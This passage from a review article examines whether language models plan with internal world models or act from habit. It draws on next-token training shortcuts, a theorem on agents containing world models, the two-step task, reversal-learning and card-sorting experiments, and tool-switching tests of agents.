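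During training, however, the model is given the correct 1 before it has to predict 8. It can find the link that starts with 1 and copy its other end, without considering the goal. It can get the 3 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Only the first of the four steps requires looking ahead, and the shortcut makes that step harder to learn. Once the model predicts the later points perfectly, they provide no further training signal. The model then has to learn the entire backward search from the signal on one token, and a single wrong operation makes the answer no better than a guess. With C candidate operations for each of the search's l steps, there are C^l combinations to try.

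Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by training networks of two different designs on 200,000 such maps, until the networks made no errors on the training examples. On new maps with the same number and length of paths, the networks found the right path about as often as guessing would, roughly one time in d for d paths. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This resembles a habit, since each point triggered the next regardless of the goal.

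Networks did far better when they were trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. In another variant, the experimenters hid the correct earlier tokens during training. Most networks then failed to learn even the training examples, but those trained on some of the easier maps solved new problems too. The networks could therefore represent a solution, but ordinary next-token training had failed to find it.

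Blondel and colleagues respond that a network must look ahead to reach the lowest possible error, so one that guesses the first step has not reached it, and the objective is not at fault. They cite a 2024 paper by Frydenlund, which attributes such failures to misleading correlations and weak supervision rather than to an inherent incapacity. Bachmann and Nagarajan also accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, so the remaining disagreement is about whether training will reach the right one, which they doubt. Bachmann has since worked on alternatives to ordinary next-token prediction, which makes a model commit to one token at each step without exploring several continuations. To address this, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues propose a training method called latent lookahead in *Thinking into the Future*.

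The map problem is an extreme case, since only one token in each answer depends on the goal and nothing before it gives a hint. A chain of thought can supply the hint, because a model that first writes the path backwards can then copy it in the right order without hidden look-ahead. Reinforcement learning also removes part of the shortcut, because the model continues from its own tokens instead of the correct ones and loses the reward if its first step is wrong. The argument applies most directly to latent planning learned in pretraining, and even there it shows only that planning can fail to emerge.

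### What competence implies

Another argument starts from what an agent can do rather than how it was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. At least two actions must be available, and their effects must have fixed probabilities. The agent must see the full state and not choose at random. A goal may require it to reach certain states or take certain actions in order, and may offer alternatives. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least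 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11-step goals and at most 0.024 for one that can handle 1,001-step goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. When P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0015 even for 1,001-step goals, which is larger than P itself. A competent agent may therefore know little about a command that very occasionally destroys data.

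The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a command succeeds. The agent will run the command 100 times, but first it presses button A to bet on at most k successes or button B to bet on more than k. An agent that plays well presses B when k is low and A when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, the command succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The observer only needs to see which button the agent presses for different values of k.

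The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in the very next step, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. From those choices, one can learn at most which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Likewise, some networks trained on routes predict the next turn well without a coherent map. But the exception depends on what an agent can achieve, not on how it learned, so a language model that learned from next-token prediction still falls under the theorem if it can achieve goals that take many steps.

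Two of the theorem's assumptions fit language models badly, because the models usually choose tokens with some randomness and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. When the agent chooses with some randomness, the recovered model is less accurate and the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that offer two alternatives, not at every goal of a given length.

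Whether any language model meets the competence condition is an empirical question. Repairing most faults does not show that a coding agent could choose well between bets about a hundred future commands. If it failed at such bets, the theorem would not apply, but the agent might still have a predictive model that covers the tasks it does well.

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, sounds similar but establishes less. People often summarise it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. Conant and Ashby proved that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than necessary, it always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. By this standard, a list of the right heater setting for every room temperature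 is a model of the room, even though the list cannot be used to predict the next temperature. A set of habits could therefore satisfy the theorem as well as a predictive model could.

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they assume an agent with many goals. An agent with one goal needs only one good action for each state, and those actions may reveal very little about the environment. To choose well among many different bets, an agent needs information about what its actions lead to.

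### From a recoverable model to one in use

The theorem shows that the agent's policy, its complete pattern of choices, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses such a reconstruction when it acts. Suppose a harbour has a printed list of the best departure time for each ship on each day. Someone who had the list and knew how deep each ship sits in the water could work out a good deal about the tides. A captain can follow the same list without knowing anything about tides, because whoever wrote it already predicted them.

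An agent could in principle choose its actions just by looking up the best one for each history and goal in a table. The method of Richens and colleagues would still recover an accurate model from that table. In Rosen's terms, the agent would contain information about the future, but it would not compute predictions that change its present state.

A full table would be far too large for a real network. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, which makes it more plausible that a broadly competent network computes its choices from shared knowledge about the environment. This argument relies on limited storage and isn't part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of n goals, and a network could store the answers to those.

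A table and a predictive model can produce the same choices while the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, their choices differ, much as those of model-based and model-free rats would after a reward is devalued. An agent with a predictive model can correct one fact and so adjust every choice that depends on it, whereas a table needs a new entry for each goal.

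## The two-step task: separating stored values from use of a model

A devaluation test usually gives only one comparison per animal. The two-step task gives many in a single session, because after some ordinary wins and losses, a learner with stored values and a learner with a predictive model make different next choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task for people in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), and other researchers have since described it in words to language models.

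Each trial has two choices. The first is between options A and B. Option A leads to state X 70 per cent of the time (a common transition) and to state Y 30 per cent of the time (a rare transition). For option B, the percentages are reversed. In either state, participants then choose between two further options, which give a reward with different probabilities. The transition percentages stay fixed, but the chances of reward drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

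Suppose a participant picks A, reaches Y by a rare transition and gets a reward. Someone who repeats whatever led to a reward will pick A again. But the reward came from an option in Y, and B leads to Y more often, so someone who takes the transitions into account will switch to B.

### How each learner values the first choice

A model-free learner stores a value for each option and corrects it by a prediction error, the difference between what it received and what it expected. Let r be 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and let the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, set the size of the correction. In its simplest form, the update after choosing A is

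Q_MF(A) ← Q_MF(A) + α·[r − Q_MF(A)]

The second state does not appear in this formula, so a reward raises the value of A by the same amount whether the transition was common or rare. The learner updates the value of the option it chose in the second state in the same way. In the fuller version that Daw and colleagues fitted to their data, a parameter λ sets what the learner uses to update the value of its first choice. At λ = 1 it uses only the final reward, as above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the value already stored for the second choice.

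A model-based learner multiplies the transition probabilities by the values of the second states:

Q_MB(A) = 0.7·V(X) + 0.3·V(Y)

Q_MB(B) = 0.3·V(X) + 0.7·V(Y)

V(X) and V(Y) are the stored values of the best options in X and Y, respectively. Even this learner relies on stored values for the second choice, so only the first choice can show whether it uses a model.

Because people may do both, researchers combine the two values with a weight w between 0 and 1, as Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, set out:

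Q(A) = w·Q_MB(A) + (1 − w)·Q_MF(A)

Control is purely model-free at w = 0 and purely model-based at w = 1. The learner chooses the option with the higher combined value more often than the other option. Many versions also include a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome.

### One trial, worked through

In this example, all values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1. The learner chooses A, reaches Y by the rare transition, picks an option there and receives a reward of 1.

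The stored value of A becomes 0 + 0.5·(1 − 0) = 0.5, and the value of B stays at 0. A model-free learner therefore repeats A.

The stored value of the option in Y also rises to 0.5, so V(Y) = 0.5 and V(X) = 0. The model-based value of A is 0.7·0 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.15, and that of B is 0.3·0 + 0.7·0.5 = 0.35. A model-based learner therefore switches to B. A learner that mixes stored and model-based values favours A when w is below about 0.71.

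The same reasoning covers all four kinds of trial. The table gives the first choice that becomes more likely on the next one.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

### What people do

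Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials for Daw and colleagues. As a group, they repeated the first choice more often after a reward, which is consistent with using stored values. But this effect was weaker after a rare transition, which stored values alone can't explain. The median weight on the model-based values was 39 per cent, with wide variation between people.

With w = 0.39, the trial above gives A a combined value of about 0.36 and B about 0.14. If the same reward had followed a common transition, the values would have been 0.44 and 0.06. A typical participant would tend to repeat A in both cases, but less strongly after the rare transition. This difference is the evidence that the participant uses a model, even if they don't switch to B every time.

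The number of rewards a participant collects is a poor guide to how they chose. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated both strategies and found that model-based planning earned no more in this version of the task. Doing well at the task therefore doesn't show that a language model plans, so researchers have to look at when it repeats a choice and when it switches.

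### GPT-3 and the CogBench models

The earliest prominent result for a language model is now mainly of historical interest. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the task to the largest GPT-3 model as a story about space travel. GPT-3 first chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, and each ship reached its named planet 70 per cent of the time. On arrival, GPT-3 chose one of two aliens to trade with and received treasure or junk. The prompt listed all earlier trips and their results, and GPT-3 answered without writing out any reasoning.

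In 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to repeat it after one led to junk. Both effects were statistically significant, the first much more clearly than the second. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The sizes of the two statistical tests suggest that they compared rare with common transitions that had the same outcome. If so, any learner with w above zero should show both effects, even one that relies mostly on stored values. Binz and Schulz also found the result hard to reconcile with GPT-3's answers to three well-known trick questions, which test whether people override a tempting first answer. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three.

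In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran the same story on 35 models, by default with 100 simulations of 20 rounds each. They measured how much a reward's effect on whether the model repeated its first choice depended on the type of transition, and scaled the result so that a random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1. The commercial models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher.

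GPT-4's score does not necessarily mean that it gave more weight to a predictive model than people do, because the measure also depends on how consistently a learner chooses. Two learners with the same w will score differently if one often picks the lower-valued option at random, as people do. Coda-Forno and colleagues removed most of that randomness from the models by having them always give their most probable answer.

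Larger models scored higher, but the amount of training text and the use of code in training made no clear difference. The size effect is somewhat uncertain because several companies had not published their models' sizes, so Coda-Forno and colleagues used the best information available.

Asking five of the models to break the problem into steps raised their average score by 65 per cent. Asking them to identify the relevant concepts and principles first, and then reason from them, raised it by 119 per cent. The same network can therefore look more or less model-based depending on whether it writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The second instruction may have helped the models represent the structure of the task, or it may have led them to recall what they had read about similar tasks.

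### How a habit can produce the same pattern

In 2015, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that some model-free strategies can pass for model-based ones in this task. A learner could follow four rules:

- after a reward in X, choose A
- after a reward in Y, choose B
- after no reward in X, choose B
- after no reward in Y, choose A

These rules reproduce the model-based column of the table exactly. For example, if A leads to Y through a rare transition and a reward follows, a learner using the second rule chooses B next. Yet a learner can follow these rules without representing where A and B lead.

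Ordinary learning from reward can produce such rules. Because the chances of reward change slowly, a state that has just given a reward will probably give one again. Suppose the best option in Y is currently rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the best one in X 30 per cent. Choosing B then leads to a reward on 0.7·0.7 + 0.3·0.3 = 58 per cent of trials, and choosing A on 42 per cent. A model-free learner that stores separate values of A and B for each result of the previous trial will learn to value B more than A after a reward in Y. This learner resembles the rat whose stored values depend on how hungry it is.

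This objection is especially strong for language models, because the text they read always includes the results of earlier trials. The space-travel story makes the shortcut even easier, because each spaceship is named after the planet it usually reaches. A model could pick the spaceship named after the planet most recently mentioned with treasure. It would then switch spaceships after a rewarded rare transition without using the 70 and 30 per cent transition probabilities. Daw and colleagues labelled the first options with Tibetan characters that gave no clue to where they led, so participants had to learn the transitions from experience.

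An experimenter can separate the two explanations by announcing that the routes have swapped, so that A now usually leads to Y. A model-based learner can use the new probabilities to change its first choice at once, while a learner following the four rules will choose wrongly until it replaces them. Without such a change, the usual comparison of one trial with the next can't rule out a sophisticated habit.

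The pattern could also come from training data. Binz and Schulz switched to program-generated tasks partly because GPT-3's training data might have included the written scenarios they used first. A new sequence of wins and losses prevents a model from recalling the exact trials, but the model could still have learned how a model-based learner responds after a rare transition. Papers have described Daw's task since 2011, and they often explain that response.

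### Prediction errors inside Llama

Since several strategies can produce the same choices, some researchers have looked for traces of the learning process in the hidden states. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors. These are prediction errors that take into account the value of the state an action leads to, as well as any immediate reward:

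δ = r + γ·max Q(next state) − Q(current state, action)

The maximum is over the actions available in the next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A learner can use such errors to credit earlier actions for a later reward without simulating what those actions lead to.

Llama 3 70B, an open model, played a simplified two-step task in 100 runs of 30 rounds. It learned only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best sequence of choices, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed at chance.

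Demircan and colleagues then scored three explanations of Llama's choices by how improbable each explanation made those choices, so lower scores are better. A model-free learner that took later rewards into account scored 2,729. One that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule based on how often Llama had made each choice before scored 5,745, which was worse than chance. Simple repetition therefore does not explain Llama's choices in this task.

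The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break each hidden state down into a few active features. One feature in layer 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted learner's temporal-difference error. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and the learner fitted its choices less well. The fit did not worsen when they instead set to zero the feature in that layer least related to the error. Llama's performance therefore depended on something that resembles a prediction error.

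The result suggests that Llama used stored values, but it does not show that Llama used them instead of a model. In this version of the task, a given first choice always led to the same state. Without rare transitions, the two kinds of learner would come to make the same choices. Demircan and colleagues also did not fit a model-based learner to Llama's choices, so they could not have found that it fitted better.

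Prediction errors can also occur alongside planning. Daw and colleagues scanned the ventral striatum, a brain region previously linked to model-free prediction errors. Activity there reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each participant's choices.

Another experiment by Demircan and colleagues raises the same difficulty in Llama, because it involved no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and had to predict the next point. Some of Llama's features matched a successor representation, a table of how often the walk is likely to visit each point after the current one. Their correlations with this table reached 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a plain record of which point follows which.

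A learner can use temporal-difference errors to build a successor representation, a table of predictions about future states. If it then learns which states are now worth reaching, it could use the table to guide its choices even after a devaluation. Temporal-difference errors inside a model are therefore evidence about how it learns, but they don't show whether it learns the values of actions or what will follow them.

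### Predicting people's choices and the dispute over Centaur

Two-step results for models released in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Da Pelo and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and the older GPT-4o, but they measured how well the models predicted a person's choices. They did not report whether the models themselves would repeat a choice or switch after a rare transition, so the results can't show whether newer models are more model-based than GPT-4 was.

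Da Pelo and colleagues were responding to claims about Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues created Centaur in 2025 by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, and the two-step task was part of their evidence. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets but its structure stayed the same.

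The usual measure of such predictions is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, and the five general models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 without training on the human data. A standard mixture of model-free and model-based learning scored 0.61. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that they estimated the general models' probabilities by repeated sampling, so those models' scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

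The general models' prompts also included a retrieved document describing the task's reward structure. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's reward information from this document, the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the score for guessing, which means much of the fit had come from the supplied information.

A model can score well on this measure without using the mechanism that people use. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A rule that always predicts a repeat with probability 0.8 scores 0.50, though it ignores rewards and transitions. It predicts well because its input, the person's last choice, already reflects whatever the person learned.

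In a reversal-learning task, the better of two options changes halfway through. A rule that repeats the previous choice can predict most of an adaptive learner's choices, but it fails to adapt when it runs by itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore had Centaur both predict others' choices and continue from its own. Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama model, but it adapted less after the change, and in some runs it never switched.

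This weakness may not apply to the two-step task. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, Centaur's creators did let it play that task by itself, and its runs ranged from model-free to model-based in about the same proportions as people's. But its training had rewarded agreement with human choices, including choices in this task, so it could have learned the human pattern without learning to calculate as people do.

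Da Pelo and colleagues go further and give Centaur no credit for model-based evaluation because, they argue, it produces each choice in a single pass through the network, with no explicit representation of the transition probabilities. Their argument is based on Centaur's design, but a single pass through 80 layers could still combine transition probabilities with the values of the second states. Finding out whether it does would require measuring Centaur's hidden states.

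## Changing the rewards or the rules after a response is established

In the two-step task, the reward probabilities change slowly. In other experiments, the experimenter waits until a model has settled on a response, then abruptly changes the rewards or the rules. Keeping the old response suggests habit, and switching quickly suggests that the model has worked out what the change means, but neither is conclusive.

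The model's established response depends on the conversation text, which contains a full record of its earlier choices and their results each time it chooses. A rat pressing a lever has no such record, so persisting with a response after the rewards or rules change may not mean the same thing in the two cases.

### Reversals with unreliable feedback

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 make 250 consecutive choices between two planets, E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. In one hidden state, E won 80 per cent of the time and V 20 per cent. In another the odds were reversed, and in a third both planets won half the time. A state ended once the model had chosen the target planet (normally the better one) in at least 7 of its last 10 choices,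 or after 16 trials if it had not.

The researchers told the models that the better planet might change several times, but not when it would change. Each model completed 200 runs with the states in a fixed order and 200 with them in random order. The models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93 per cent of wins, but they seldom switched after losses. In the table, the first figure is for the fixed order and the second for the random order.

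| | Switched after a loss | Further choices of the old planet after a reversal | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 3.8% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% / 21.0% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% / 20.9% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

The human figures come from a separate data set, so the comparison is approximate. A player who tossed a coin would win half the trials in every state, or 125 of 250. With the states in a fixed order, Gemini-3-Flash won barely more than that and the other two models won fewer. Persistence lowers a player's score in this task because a state ends early if the player happens to be on the better planet but lasts the full 16 trials if the player stays on the worse one.

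Staying after a loss is not always a mistake, though. Suppose a player has been winning on E, and on each trial there is a 10 per cent chance that V has just become the better planet. (This leaves out the state in which the planets are equal.) A loss on E has a probability of 0.8 if the change has happened and 0.2 if it has not. After one loss, the probability that V is now better is

0.1·0.8 / (0.1·0.8 + 0.9·0.2) ≈ 0.31

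so the player should stay. After a second loss in a row the probability rises to about 0.71, and the player should switch. Someone who followed this reasoning would choose the old planet about three more times after a reversal. People came close to that, while the models took from 7 to 27 choices. Their long stays after reversals are therefore better evidence of rigidity than their low rate of switching after single losses.

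Wang and colleagues also fitted learning models to the choices. The simpler model updates the chosen planet's value like the model-free learner in the two-step task, but counts a loss as −1 and has a separate learning rate for losses. If the chosen planet has a value of 0.8 and the other 0, a single loss brings the chosen planet's value below the other's at the loss rate fitted to the human data (0.755). It takes two losses in a row at Gemini-3-Flash's rate of about 0.26, five at GPT-5.2's rate of about 0.11, and twenty at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 0.03. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these rates as literal mechanisms. When they let a result on one planet also change the value of the other, Gemini-3-Flash's loss rate fell to about 0.15.

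In random order, the models stayed longer on the old planet but won more than in the fixed order. The order may explain part of this. In the fixed order, the advantage always switches to the other planet. In random order, it returns to the same planet about a quarter of the time, after a period in which the two were equal. Staying is then correct, but the measure as Wang and colleagues define it would still count it as persistence.

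In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), the same group had found rigid choices in a task without reversals. The models learned slowly from each result but nearly always chose the option with the higher estimated value. When two options were equally good, a few early wins were enough to fix a preference for one.

### A stated rule that stops being true

A model may also stay with an option because someone has told it the option is good. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose their opponent, Sam or Alex, in each round. For the first 40 rounds, choosing one opponent, say Sam, gave a 70 per cent chance of winning. For the next 40, Alex was the better choice. In half of the conditions, the prompt included a rule such as "Sam is not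 very good at this game".

All four models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, responded less to the change when they had the rule. The effect was largest in GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt consider this qualitatively similar to human behaviour, since people also respond less to changed odds when following a rule. Extended reasoning was not a general remedy, because its effects varied between models.

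This kind of persistence may come from a wrong prediction rather than from habit. A model might keep choosing Sam because it predicts that he will play badly, giving the user's statement too much weight against the evidence. If Sam still lost 70 per cent of his rounds, five rounds in a row without beating him would happen only about once in 400 attempts, so even a player who trusted the statement should have doubted it well before the 40 rounds were over. But the sentence about Sam may also have led the models to name him without predicting anything about the next round, and we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right.

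### Tools that stop working

Agents face a similar problem when a service they rely on fails. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of tools for scheduling meetings. The groups differed only in their names and descriptions, and only one group worked at a time. Calls to the others returned only a failure message. The test ran for 90 turns, and the working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65.

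Ye saved each session at the later change points and continued it in several ways. In one branch the working group stayed the same, in another an earlier group worked again, and in a third a group that had never worked before began to work. The branches shared the same history, so any difference between them came from the change. Ye ran 16 such trees of sessions for each of four models and tested no people.

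Agents had the most trouble after a switch to a group that had never worked before. MiMo-V2.5 completed its task in 60 per cent of turns, compared with 100 per cent in the branch without a change. The corresponding figures were 66 and 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 39 and 80 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 87 and 98 per cent for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 did well partly because it kept calling several groups. Only a quarter of its calls went to the newly working group, but a turn counted as complete if at least one call reached that group and the agent met the other requirements. An agent that called all three groups every time could complete its tasks without detecting any change. But GPT-5.5 did vary its calls. It used the same set of groups throughout only 9 per cent of the periods between changes, while the other models did so in at least half.

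DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour looks more like a habit. In many runs, nearly all or nearly none of its calls went to the working group, depending largely on which group it had settled on early. However, Ye counts a return to the old group as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group first, and some agents may never have settled on one or may still have been trying out older options.

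Two models adapted much better when an added instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored adaptation by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the right group after each change, so a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly improved. The two stronger models could evidently switch, but had not done so reliably without the instruction. Their improvement is not evidence that they planned, because an agent can repeat what worked and drop what failed without predicting what a tool will do.

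*Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) also reports that performance depended on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 struggled when the rules of a game changed without warning halfway through 20 trials, unless the prompt included aids such as summaries of earlier trials.

### Card sorting and hidden contexts

In some tasks, language models have adapted faster than people. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a player matches items to cards by colour, shape or number without being told which attribute counts. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 played 64 rounds, as did 120 people.

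All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made significantly more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. The four better models made more perseverative errors (matching by the old rule after a change) than other errors, whereas people showed the opposite pattern. A player can't know that the rule has changed until a match fails, so even a perfect player makes at least one perseverative error after each change. A player who makes few other mistakes will therefore have mostly perseverative errors, so this pattern does not mean that the models are more rigid than people.

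The difference from the planet task may lie in the feedback. In card sorting, when a card that should match is wrong, the rule must have changed, whereas the better planet produces a loss a fifth of the time by chance. Li and colleagues point out that the best strategy in card sorting is to keep an attribute after a success and try another after a failure. A model can follow that strategy without predicting anything, so fast adaptation in this task is weak evidence of planning. The two studies also used different models, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the task.

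In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which the player saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered "left" or "right". The correct answers to all four words reversed at unannounced points. A player who learns each word separately has to get each one wrong before changing the answer. But a player who represents the hidden context that determines the answers can conclude from one error that it has changed, and get the other three words right straight away.

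Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if the answer immediately after the first error was correct more often than chance. People had a larger share of successful sessions than any group of models. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than the open Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, and among the open models the share grew with size. In successful sessions, accuracy on the trial after the error rose to over 90 per cent for people and about 80 per cent for models. The share of successful sessions is more informative than this rise, which is partly a result of using the same trial to decide which sessions were successful.

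In successful sessions, more than in unsuccessful ones, the models' higher layers tended to encode the difference between the contexts in a similar way for different words and responses. When Zeng and Wang trained models further to strengthen this arrangement, successful sessions became 2.7 times as common. This supports the view that the models used a representation of the context, at least in those sessions. Behaviour alone would be weaker evidence after several reversals, because a model could learn to reverse all its answers after any error. This is a version of the sophisticated-habit objection to the two-step task.

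Even inferring a change from one error is still reacting to that error. A model that predicted the change could switch before it lost. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) tested whether models could do this, using rewards that alternated between two options every two trials. None of the models recognised the pattern in 20 repetitions, although most could switch after a loss in a simpler task. These models were from an earlier generation, and they failed to find the pattern, which has to happen before any planning based on it.

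### Copying and greed in Gemma 2

The studies so far leave open whether a model repeats an action because it has been rewarded or merely because it has occurred often. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes in Gemma 2, a family of open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models chose among ten buttons with different average rewards. The researchers wrote the history of earlier choices, starting with random ones and then repeating the last action up to 100 times.

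The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the reward that action had earned. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this tendency frequency bias. It is the closest parallel in these studies to a habit formed by repetition, even though the model had not chosen the repeated actions. They suspect that pretraining produces the bias, because other systems trained by imitation also copy earlier actions.

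The larger model had a different weakness, which the researchers call greediness. It favoured the best button among those it had already tried and left others untested. With written reasoning, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65 per cent of ten buttons in 50 steps, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent. Without it, all three tried about a quarter. Greedy choices depend on reward, so they resemble model-free control more than they resemble repetition.

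The researchers then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often. The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. It identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on a correct calculation a "knowing-doing gap".

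Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning reduced some of these problems. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices in which the 2-billion-parameter model copied the most common action fell from 70 to 35 per cent, but the share stayed high when there were many repetitions. Training also made the model try more buttons, and an extra reward for untried ones raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that could reason. Schmied and colleagues did not test frontier models, so these percentages may not apply to them.

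### Why slow reversal is not proof of habit

In a reversal experiment, the model continues to see results after the change, so how fast it switches depends on both how much it learns from each result and how it chooses. A model-free learner with a high learning rate can reverse after one loss, while a model-based learner may reverse slowly because its model gives a change a low probability or because it relies on a rule from the user. Centaur's failure to switch in some of Namazova and colleagues' runs is ambiguous for the same reason.

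Outcome devaluation avoids much of this difficulty because the subject sees no results during the test that it could learn from. Passing therefore does not depend on how quickly the subject learns.

A search in October 2026 found no published experiment of this kind on a language model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines one. The experimenter would train an agent by rewarding it, then either set the reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper also warns that there are many ways to solve such simple tasks.

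Researchers have run parts of this kind of experiment separately. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), models learned from the payouts of slot machines and then chose between new pairs of machines without feedback. A machine that paid 21 dollars might have been the worse of its original pair, and one that paid 18 dollars the better of its own. A model that compares payouts should prefer the 21-dollar machine, while one that relies on which machine used to win should prefer the 18-dollar machine. A follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), tested four models on five tasks. Spelling out the comparison between two machines generally improved choices within the original pairs but worsened choices between new ones. These experiments show that a test without feedback works on language models, but neither study changed the value of an outcome.

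*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did vary the consequences. When the prompt linked a piece of writing to a harmful cause, judges preferred it to the same model's ordinary competition entry only 40.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. But the models had no earlier experience of earning the outcome, and developers had probably trained them to avoid the causes the researchers picked, so the wording may have triggered a trained reluctance directly.

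### A devaluation test for a language model

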